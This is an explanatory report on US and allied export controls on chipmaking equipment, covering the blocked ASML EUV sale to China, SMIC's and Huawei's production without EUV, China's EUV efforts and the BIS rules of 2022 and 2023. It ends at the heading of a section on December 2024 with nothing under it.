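# Export controls on chipmaking equipment and US measures to secure domestic chip production

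## How chips are made, and what governments can forbid or order

Export controls on chipmaking equipment are legal limits on who may buy the machines, parts and software used to turn silicon into computer chips. The United States has tightened these limits since 2018, chiefly to keep China from producing the advanced chips needed for artificial intelligence (AI) and modern weapons. Over the same period, it has also tried to increase domestic chip production, using grants, tariffs and emergency powers that date from the Korean War. Both efforts affect a small group of companies, and a measure that helps one can hurt the other.

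### From wafer to AI chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), a guide for the Dutch machine maker ASML, describes what happens to the wafer inside a fab, or chip factory. The fab first lays down a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material and coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and shrinks that pattern onto the wafer. In the most common kind of photoresist, the areas that the light strikes become soluble. Developing washes them away, and gases or chemical baths etch the exposed pattern. The fab also bombards parts of the silicon with ions to adjust how well they conduct electricity, which creates the chip's transistors, or tiny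 switches.

The fab repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. According to Li, the whole process takes thousands of steps and more than three months from design to production. A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into chips, or dies, and a packaging plant mounts each one on a base that connects it to other parts.

An AI accelerator, a chip used to train and run AI models, combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with fast memory in a single package. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) that China faces bottlenecks in logic, memory and packaging. They judge logic the hardest to replicate, and within logic production, lithography has the most concentrated supply.

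### Light, water and mirrors

Lithography sets how small a chip's features can be. The governing formula is the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and k₁ stands for everything else in the printing process. Because engineers can lower k₁ only so far, the large gains come from shorter wavelengths or larger apertures.

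The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). In air, their aperture could never exceed 1. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that from 2003 the company raised it to 1.35 by putting a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion DUV. With k₁ at about 0.27, the formula gives a smallest feature of roughly 38 nanometres.

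Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Their standard aperture is only 0.33, yet the much shorter wavelength more than makes up for it: ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 13 nanometres, and 8 for the newest model, with an aperture of 0.55. (These are real lengths. A "7 nm" chip belongs to a generation, or node, whose name is a label and measures nothing on the chip.)

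Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including glass and air, so the machine can't use lenses. Instead, it steers the light with mirrors of more than 100 layers each, inside a vacuum chamber. The light is also hard to produce. *Making EUV*, a company history (Hofman, 2022), describes a laser that hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, twice each, to create a plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun.

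Leading fabs print their most intricate layers with EUV machines and the rest with older DUV machines, and ASML expects chipmakers to need both for many years. A ban on DUV sales would therefore affect much more of a country's chip industry than a ban on EUV sales.

A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine patterns through multi-patterning, an expensive method that splits one dense layer into several sparser ones and exposes them in turn, so that the lines of one pass fall between the lines of another. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, a trade article from the 10 nm era, reported that this required up to twice as many exposures in total, with longer development and smaller margins of error. The American Enterprise Institute gives a similar estimate for Chinese fabs today, of one and a half to two times the machine hours per wafer. A 7 nm logic chip passes through more than 80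 lithography steps, and an immersion machine must expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. Each added pass increases the risk of misaligning the pattern and spoiling the chip. For the 5 nm process of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, Fedasiuk and Torres cite costs 40 to 50 percent above those of its Taiwanese rival TSMC, with as few as 20 percent of chips usable. Still, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 without a single EUV machine. Withholding EUV makes advanced chips more expensive and scarcer in China, but it does not make them impossible to produce.

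### One Dutch company, many American parts

ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, which cost $150 million to $400 million each and contain over 100,000 parts. It also accounts for 90 percent of immersion DUV shipments, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Limiting a country's access to advanced lithography therefore depends, in effect, on one company and on the Dutch government, which licenses its exports.

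The US government's leverage over ASML dates from the origins of EUV technology. A Japanese researcher, Hiroo Kinoshita, projected the first EUV images in the mid-1980s, but the US Department of Energy then paid for early work at two national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and American chipmakers including Intel formed a consortium to develop the technology for industry. ASML began working with that consortium in 1999. In 2013 it bought Cymer, the San Diego company whose light source it had chosen, and ASML's *San Diego at a glance* shows that it still develops light sources there. Hofman lists other critical modules that ASML buys in the United States: the droplet generator, sensors, and the stages and handlers that move the reticle. The mirrors and lasers come from Germany.

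This history is also why nobody has caught up with ASML quickly. The company spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, and nine years passed between its first pre-production machine and the first phone with an EUV-made chip. A rival would have to reproduce ASML's supply chain as well as its machine.

### Powers that restrict sales

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main American statute governing exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export laws, it has no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules and runs the licensing.

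An exporter first checks whether its product is on the Commerce Control List and needs a licence for the country in question. An unlisted product may also need a licence because of its buyer or intended use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), Commerce must decide an application, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other agencies within nine days. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disputes go through two committees to a board of cabinet secretaries and, if a member appeals, to the President. The agencies are supposed to finish within 90 days, but various actions pause the count, and the President has no deadline.

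The practical effect of a licence requirement depends largely on the review policy that BIS attaches to it. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them, so the requirement works almost as a ban. The U.S. Code also lets Commerce impose conditions on a licence, and suspend or revoke it later.

BIS can also impose controls by letter, without first publishing a rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS told makers of chip-design software in May 2025 that they needed licences for sales to China. It dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Because the government can impose and lift such controls quickly, it can also use them in negotiations.

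BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations it considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them listed goods. Companies can get around the list by reorganising. In November 2020 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design group, sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS did not add Honor to the list, and Honor went back to working with American suppliers.

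The foreign direct product rule applies US export law to goods that never enter the United States. If a fab in Taiwan makes a chip for a Chinese customer using equipment that is itself the product of certain US technology, the chip can fall under that law, even though the fab, the seller and the buyer are all foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020 and to chipmaking tools in 2024. Under the regulations as BIS published them in August 2026, some of those tools can be covered simply because they contain a chip from a plant that relies on US technology.

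Under a separate test based on American content, a foreign-made product bound for most countries, including China, is normally exempt from US rules if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value. For certain advanced chipmaking tools headed to China the threshold is zero, so one American chip of a controlled type can bring the whole machine under US law unless an exemption applies. For one class of lithography equipment, the zero threshold lapses if the exporting country controls the same equipment itself, as Japan has since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024. US jurisdiction over foreign machines thus serves partly to push allies to adopt their own controls.

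### Powers that secure supply

Export law has also been used to keep goods at home. After the Second World War, with factories in Europe and East Asia in ruins, Congress kept wartime export controls mainly to stop foreign demand from draining American supplies and driving up prices. The regulations still include "short supply" as a ground for control. The 2018 Act goes further by requiring Commerce to deny a licence for any export that would do significant harm to the US defence industrial base (Section 4815 of the U.S. Code, 2023). Such harm includes reducing the availability of an American product that the Defense Department is likely to buy.

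Most measures to secure chip supply rest on different laws from export controls. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' and finance production for national defence. Congress can also pay companies to build and make the money conditional on promises. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided roughly $50 billion for the chip industry. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on imports that the government finds to threaten national security.

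Politicians and reporters tend to call any of these a "mandate", a word that covers at least four different things. The quickest way to tell them apart is to look at what happens to a company that refuses.

| | Chip example | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A chipmaker must fill a priority defence contract before its other work | It breaks the law |
| Condition | A company that takes a federal grant must limit its expansion in China | It goes without the grant |
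| Incentive | The government offers to pay part of the cost of a new American fab | It loses nothing it had |
| Threat | A President announces tariffs on chipmakers that do not build in the United States | It risks a tariff that may never come |

As of early December 2026, no known US measure simply orders a company to make chips. The closest is a priority contract, which changes whose order the company fills first.

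Some measures are hard to classify. In August 2025 BIS approved sales to China of two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. The payment was formally a condition, since either company could have declined the licence. But the government had created the need for a licence, and a company facing the loss of a large market may not feel free to decline. The Congressional Research Service questioned the legal authority for the arrangement, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for considering a licence.

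### The case for doing both, and the worry

The argument for combining export controls with domestic chip production starts from the world's dependence on Taiwan. By estimates from the early 2020s, Taiwanese companies made about 60 percent of the world's chips, and TSMC alone made over 90 percent of the most advanced generation. American plants made 12 percent of the world's chips in 2021. China claims Taiwan, and one US government analysis estimated that a Chinese blockade would cost the world economy up to $2.5 trillion. Denying China equipment slows its chipmakers but doesn't reduce the dependence on Taiwan, while new fabs in Arizona or Texas do the reverse. The argument for doing both is that export controls can slow China during the years it takes to build the fabs.

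Many Taiwanese regard the world's dependence on their fabs as a "silicon shield" that discourages China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to help if it does. On this view, moving advanced fabs to America weakens the shield. So do controls that cut China off from Taiwan's best chips, because China then has less to lose. Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, doubts that the shield exists, since Beijing may not weigh costs as outsiders expect. If Pottinger is right, the case for building fabs outside Taiwan is stronger.

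The main worry about the policy is that controls may cut toolmakers' revenue and so weaken the suppliers on which new American fabs depend. Toolmakers pay for the next generation of machines out of sales of the current one, and China has been among their largest customers. It accounted for nearly $12 billion of ASML's revenue in 2024, more than a third of the total. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024.

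Congress wrote this worry into the 2018 Act. In the statement of policy, found in the U.S. Code, Congress called for restricting exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential, but only "after full consideration of the impact on the economy". It also stated that American technological leadership depends on firms that can compete in world markets, and that controls imposed by one country alone are less effective when buyers can get the goods elsewhere.

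It is harder to establish how much damage lost sales have done. The export figures omit American sales that pass through third countries, and they do not show what companies cut from their research as a result of losing sales. The Chinese market might also have closed without the controls, since Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014 and its policies put more pressure on foreign suppliers as Chinese ones improve. The dispute is therefore largely about whether American and allied firms would have kept that market without the controls. Even if they would eventually have lost it, a toolmaker that expected several more good years of Chinese sales has reason to object.

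Each measure can be assessed by the legal power the government used, what it forbade or required, the reason officials gave, and who bears the burden. An export ban costs the seller revenue, taxpayers fund a grant, importers are the first to pay a tariff, and a priority order makes some other customer wait. Export controls and efforts to secure domestic production can also undermine each other. A ban on sales may weaken a supplier that American fabs need, and a push for home production may lose the goodwill of allies whose export controls the US needs.

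## The refusal to sell EUV machines to China

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export one EUV machine to a chipmaker in China. The United States objected, and the licence expired unused in 2019. SMIC, the reported buyer, later made advanced chips with older equipment. The effect of the refusal therefore depends on how much SMIC can produce without EUV, what that costs, and how soon China could build its own EUV machine.

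### How the licence lapsed

ASML has never named its customer. The Nikkei Asian Review identified it as SMIC and dated the order to April 2018, according to Silicon UK's *US 'Pressured' Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. The machine cost $150 million. The Reuters report *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) reconstructs the American response, largely from unnamed sources.

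US officials first examined whether they could block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited ASML's machine to see whether its American content passed the 25 percent threshold for US jurisdiction. One source said it did not. The machine's light source comes from San Diego, but the test counts only American parts that are themselves under export control, as the Dutch trade minister, Kaag (2020), explained to parliament in *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma*. The German mirrors and lasers also add to the non-American share of the machine's value.

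That left the United States with only persuasion, and the two governments held at least four rounds of talks. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts several times to discuss the security risks, and the two sides also met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, visiting the Netherlands, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the export. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the issue with Dutch officials, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what could follow if China acquired the technology.

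The licence had already expired by then, on 30 June, so the White House visit could only have influenced its renewal. A public Dutch database shows no new licence in the eight weeks when the government would normally have considered one, and in January 2020 ASML said it was still waiting for an answer to a new application. Alper and colleagues concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but neither government has confirmed it.

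The Dutch government needed no new law to refuse. Lithography equipment falls under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement through which member countries coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The European Union writes changes to the arrangement's control list into its own regulation, and member states handle the licensing. These rules don't oblige a government to reject an application. Kaag told parliament that Dutch policy was to judge each export case by case and in advance. A later ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, lists the criteria as the nature of the goods, the stated use and the user. The Americans had no formal means of stopping ASML, as van Gerven pointed out at the time in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, but the list allowed them to appeal to a commitment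 the Dutch had already made.

Washington gave its reason in public only in general terms. At a press conference in The Hague, Pompeo asked allies not to "do anything that would endanger our shared security interest", but did not mention chip equipment. Rutte's office declined to discuss individual licences, and the Dutch foreign ministry said only that granting them was a matter of sovereign discretion. Kaag said the general aim of Dutch export policy was to protect security interests, including national security, and that the cabinet wanted international agreements that would also keep the chip supply chain working. No minister has explained in public why a sale that was acceptable in 2018 was no longer acceptable by the summer of 2019.

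Legally, the Netherlands blocked the sale by withholding a licence at the request of the United States, though accounts often call this an American ban. The decision bound ASML as firmly as a ban would have. In November 2019 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was considering a stronger measure, lowering the 25 percent threshold for some goods, but the licence had already lapsed by then.

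The refusal cost ASML little at first. The company still expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020 because it could keep shipping older machines, and by 2024 China provided more than a third of its revenue. The EUV decision therefore did little of the damage to toolmakers' income that critics of export controls worry about. ASML still sold EUV machines to the chipmakers that American plans depend on, including TSMC and Intel. The refusal also left SMIC free to buy the equipment it would use instead of EUV. The Dutch government began restricting some of the older machines after a 2023 understanding with the United States and Japan.

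### SMIC's 7 nm process

SMIC makes its 7 nm chips by multi-patterning on immersion machines. Fedasiuk and Torres at the American Enterprise Institute estimate that most of the immersion machines Chinese firms bought in 2024 were from ASML's NXT:1980 series. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a 2025 study by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues for the research firm SemiAnalysis, judged these machines fully capable of making 7 nm logic chips, and probably more advanced ones if someone else bears the cost. In September 2025 exporters could still ship them to China, including to some SMIC plants.

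Exposing the dozen or so critical layers two to four times each, instead of once, adds 12 to 36 passes per wafer. If, for illustration, every extra pass ruined 1 percent of the chips, 12 passes would destroy about 11 percent of the output and 36 passes about 30 percent, in addition to the losses from ordinary defects.

Ordinary defects are also much harder on AI chips than on phone chips, because AI chips are larger. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies that escape them is roughly

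yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, works through an example. If a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 percent, a die of 800 square millimetres on the same production line would have a yield of only 12 percent. By the same formula, the two dies in Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, at about 665 square millimetres each, would come out at around 18 percent. The dies in its successor, the Ascend 950, measure only about 400 square millimetres, which would raise the yield to around 35 percent. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank them. The 70 percent is an assumption, so the relation between these yields is more reliable than the figures themselves.

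Production is also slow. An Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar nodes, according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. Yields also improve more slowly when engineers discover mistakes only after months of processing.

The cost and yield figures that Fedasiuk and Torres cite for SMIC's 5 nm process come from the trade press, and SMIC has not confirmed them. It is also unclear whether the extra cost of 40 to 50 percent is per wafer or per working chip. The difference is large, because a fab that discards four out of five chips has to recover the cost of the whole wafer from the remaining fifth.

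Even with a perfect yield, SMIC's chips would be less dense than TSMC's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030, because SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20 percent and each further increase with DUV requires still more passes.

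Repeated patterning also needs very good etching machines, many of which are American. In 2024 a member of the Dutch parliament complained to the government that the Netherlands had given up EUV sales under American pressure, while American firms had been allowed to keep selling China the etching tools that made the older Dutch machines so useful. Some of the Dutch wariness towards later American requests comes from this grievance.

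### How many wafers the machines can print

Fedasiuk and Torres argue that SMIC's method, however wasteful, gives China enormous capacity. They estimate that the immersion machines Chinese firms bought in 2024 alone "could sustain several million" wafers of the 7 nm class. They give most of the inputs to that estimate, so readers can check it.

ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of sales. That gives about 90 machines. (Applying a share of sales to a count of machines is approximate, since prices differ.) Each can expose at least 275 wafers an hour. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so one machine has a ceiling of

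275 × 8,760 ≈ 2.4 million passes a year

and 90 of them have a ceiling of about 216 million. This assumes that no machine ever stops.

The next step is to divide by the number of passes each wafer needs, but Fedasiuk and Torres don't make clear whether their figure of more than 80 lithography steps includes repeated exposures. The total is 80 passes if it does and 92 to 116 if it doesn't. They also don't say how many steps need an immersion machine. Fabs can print coarse layers on older "dry" DUV machines, which have no water under the lens, and every layer moved to one frees immersion time.

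The table gives figures for these cases. Its last column is for machines that reach 70 percent of their ceiling after maintenance, set-up and idle time. That percentage is a guess, chosen to show how much downtime matters.

| Immersion passes per wafer | Wafers a year, running nonstop | Wafers a year, at 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 116 (a dozen layers exposed four times) | 1.9 million | 1.3 million |
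| 92 (a dozen layers exposed twice) | 2.3 million | 1.6 million |
| 80 (repeats already included) | 2.7 million | 1.9 million |
| 40 (half of the 80 done on dry machines) | 5.4 million | 3.8 million |

The paper's own numbers support an estimate of one to two million wafers better than "several million". At 70 percent use, the machines could process three million only if each wafer needed no more than about 50 immersion passes. That is possible, but Fedasiuk and Torres offer no evidence for it. Poor yield reduces the number of working chips but doesn't change these totals much, since they count the wafers that enter production.

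A lithography machine adds nothing to output without matching etching, deposition and inspection equipment, and many of the 90 machines probably print memory or less advanced chips. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and call the estimate conservative. Sixty thousand a month is 720,000 a year, less than a quarter of three million. Huawei is building its own fabs, which would add to this.

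The overestimate matters less than it might. SMIC could print all 720,000 wafers with 40 to 50 immersion machines, assuming 92 to 116 passes per wafer and machines running at 70 percent of their ceiling. Chinese firms bought about twice that many machines in a single year, and Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the country has several hundred DUV machines in total. They are right that China already owns enough lithography equipment for a substantial output of 7 nm logic, but this does not settle whether it can produce a substantial number of AI chips.

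### Huawei's output and the memory limit

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, China's leading AI accelerators, and SMIC makes most of the current ones. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. These figures overstate SMIC's production, because Huawei drew heavily on more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for it, in violation of export controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought the wafers through another company. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

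Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia 5.9 million AI chips. The gap in computing power is far wider. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much. That share is at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's range of estimates. These comparisons use specifications on paper, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

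Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres treat this as a printing target, but Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that the figure included dies already in stock. The 910C and the 950 each contain two dies, so Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need about 3 million dies, nearly twice Huawei's plan.

Lithography doesn't seem to be limiting Huawei's chip output this year. A wafer has room for roughly 140 dies of the newer, smaller size, of which about 50 would work at the illustrative yields above, or 80 of the older size, of which about 14 would work. At those rates, Huawei's mix of chips for 2026 would take some 100,000 wafers, about a seventh of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. Other customers want the rest, though. Phone chips use the same production lines, and Cambricon, a rival Chinese designer, is aiming for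 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

A shortage of memory limits how many AI chips China can make. Most AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast memory made of stacked dies. Chinese firms had stockpiled some 13 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, and domestic production is only starting. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips. They thought China's logic capacity could have supported more than 5 million chips if memory were unlimited.

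Their forecast for 2026 was below one million chips, well short of Epoch AI's later estimate. Yet the two agree closely on the part that depends on Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI puts at about 240,000 chips. The others get their memory elsewhere:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can already make in volume.
- 430,000 use HBM from the old stockpile or from smuggling in 2025.
- 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026, a figure that Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

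Half of Huawei's output is thus a chip designed around the shortage. It suits the first stage of answering a query, when a model processes the user's text and memory speed matters less. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei has found a use for it, though the chip has a narrower range of uses than a full accelerator.

If memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, the lack of EUV mostly affects how well each chip performs. Nvidia gets 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory in 2026, partly because its logic is denser. Epoch AI expects this advantage to grow to about nine times by 2028, while Nvidia's lead in usable HBM over China's domestic supply shrinks from 73 times to 11 times. On that forecast, the refusal to sell EUV machines will constrain Huawei more at the end of the decade than it does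 now, because memory will be easier to get while SMIC remains at 5 to 7 nm.

To compensate, Huawei links thousands of weaker chips into one system, with plans to link 8,192 at a time. It also intends to stack layers of logic so that more transistors fit into the same area. Huawei plans to bring stacking to its Ascend line only in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to do the same with much denser layers.

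### China's own EUV machine

All of this assumes that SMIC has to manage without EUV. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. According to two people with knowledge of the project, former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip at the time of the report.

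The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates a network of companies and institutes with thousands of engineers. Recruits worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk. The builders salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Some restricted components came from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. (Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.)

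The optics are the prototype's main weakness. ASML's mirrors come from the German firm Zeiss and take months to make, and the Shenzhen team has struggled to obtain anything comparable. A research institute in Changchun made the machine operational by getting EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need a great deal of work. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that progress would be meaningful once the light source was powerful and reliable enough and did not cause too much contamination. He had no doubt that this was feasible and was unsure only how long it would take.

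The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. China can move faster in some respects, since its engineers know that the method works and several have done it before. But a few working chips from a prototype would be well short of ASML's 2019 milestone, which required machines that customers could run day and night.

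In July 2026, Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun building immersion DUV machines, but still described the EUV prototype as years from production. A week later, James (2026) reported in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that the EUV prototype still had not produced any chips.

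In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an ASML EUV machine could be operating in China, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML replied that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). This doesn't rule out a resale by someone else, although a 180-ton machine that needs regular servicing by its maker would be hard to move and run unnoticed.

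Dutch trade minister Sjoerdsma told parliament on 10 July that the authorities were taking no enforcement action at that point (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). He would not say whether Washington had supplied evidence. When asked, he agreed that neither unproven allegations nor foreign pressure should steer Dutch export controls.

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its components were made in China. Li (2026) estimated in the DIGITIMES report *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source was three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Its 15 watts is far below what a commercial fab needs, because a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. The light source is also only one part of a lithography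 machine.

Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that announcements of Chinese progress were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were futile. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. Both motives concern public announcements, so they have little bearing on the Shenzhen machine, which its builders tried to keep secret. If the builders produce working chips in 2030, that will be eleven years after the Dutch licence lapsed, and volume production would take longer.

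## The US equipment rules of October 2022 and their revisions

The refusal of an export licence kept EUV machines out of China, but SMIC still made 7 nm chips. On 7 October 2022 BIS released a rule that covered fabs as well as machines. Since then, a supplier may need a licence because of the chips its customer makes, even if the product it sells is ordinary.

### Tools, fabs and people

BIS began by listing the tools it considered essential for advanced chips and requiring a licence to send them to China. It added Macau in January 2023, in case goods passed through there. The list did not cover the many tools in a fab that work equally well for old and new chips.

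BIS dealt with them by restricting what suppliers may do for certain fabs. A supplier needs a licence to send anything under US export jurisdiction, down to a screw, if it knows that the item will help to develop or make chips in a Chinese building that produces advanced ones. In a revision of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defined "advanced" as follows:

- Logic chips count if they belong to the 16/14 nm generation or a later one, or if their transistors are "non-planar", meaning that they rise above the surface of the silicon.
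- NAND flash, the memory that stores files, counts from 128 layers upwards.
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, counted if half the distance between its repeated features was 18 nm or less. BIS replaced this measure in 2024.

SMIC's 7 nm lines are well within the first threshold. A supplier of tools, materials or related software also needs a licence if it can't find out what a fab makes. A signed statement from the customer helps but isn't conclusive, and a company that deliberately avoids learning the facts breaks the rules. BIS admitted that this would be hard for firms several steps removed from the fab, and pointed out that Chinese companies could reduce the effect on themselves by being open about what they make.

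The rule also requires US citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before they ship foreign goods to an advanced Chinese fab, help someone else ship them, or install or service them there, even if the goods are outside US export law. Administrative work and legal advice don't count as help, but a manager who approves a shipment may need a licence.

Finally, BIS tried to stop China from replacing the foreign tools with its own. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled parts or equipment to Chinese companies that develop or make chipmaking tools. Several companies asked BIS to exempt tools for older chips. BIS refused because many tools work at any node and Chinese versions would weaken the other restrictions.

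BIS normally presumes denial when it reviews license applications to supply Chinese-owned fabs and toolmakers. Since 2023 it has presumed approval if the buyer can get an equivalent foreign product that is not subject to US controls, or if the buyer's owner is from the United States or a close ally.

BIS gave military reasons for the rules. It described advanced chips and the tools that make them as critical for weapons of mass destruction, the largest supercomputers and AI, which could bring "improved speed and accuracy of military decision-making, planning, and logistics". It also mentioned electronic warfare and surveillance that violates human rights. To explain why commercial fabs matter, BIS cited China's strategy of Military-Civil Fusion, which deliberately blurs the line between civilian industry and the armed forces. The thresholds can't distinguish a phone processor from one meant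 for a weapon, so the case for them depends heavily on how freely the Chinese military can draw on commercial production.

Many of the 43 public comments on the equipment rules objected that the United States had acted alone. One pointed out that no ally had told its own citizens that supporting an advanced Chinese fab might amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction. BIS answered that the danger was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar countries to agree and that it had taken "a scalpel approach".

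### October 2023: more tools, more countries

The 2023 revision made the list longer and more exact. BIS added etching, deposition and cleaning tools, along with equipment for EUV reticles. It also replaced "capable of" with "designed for" in many entries, after companies showed that the old wording covered machines from much older production lines. One entry had covered a type of tungsten deposition tool that fabs had used at 90 nm and above for more than twenty years. BIS dropped another entry because it covered tools in common use at 65 nm.

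The licence requirement for the listed tools now applied to every country under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. BIS wanted to know where the tools were going and who would use them. The restriction on supplying advanced fabs still covered only China and Macau.

BIS relaxed the limits on Americans so that an individual who works for a company from the United States or a close ally no longer needs a personal licence. Without this exemption, allied toolmakers would have had a reason not to employ Americans. The exemption does not cover American companies themselves.

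### The understanding with Japan and the Netherlands

In early 2023 the United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of advanced chipmaking tools. The three governments did not publish its terms, so outsiders can only infer them from what each government did next. On 23 July 2023 Japan added immersion lithography and other advanced tools to its export control list for all destinations. The Dutch government began to restrict exports of some of ASML's immersion machines.

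The American lithography entry of October 2023 gives some idea of where the allies' controls still differed. It covers machines with a wavelength of 193 nm or more that can print features of 45 nm or less. BIS calculates the feature size with the Rayleigh formula, setting k₁ at 0.25. An immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 comes out at

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

A dry machine can do no better than about 48 nm. The 45 nm line therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones.

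To separate newer immersion machines from older ones, BIS used overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on top of an existing one. Overlay is a sensible measure because multi-patterning depends on it. BIS put machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nm or less in one group and those with an error between 1.50 and 2.4 nm in another.

For the less accurate group, BIS dropped the 25 percent threshold for American content if the machine was going to an advanced logic fab and the exporting country had no export control of its own on such machines. In October 2023 BIS named only Japan as having such a control, so ASML's machines in that group remained exposed to US jurisdiction until the Dutch adopted their own control in September 2024. The understanding had apparently not covered these machines, or had not covered them yet.

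### December 2024: tools made abroad

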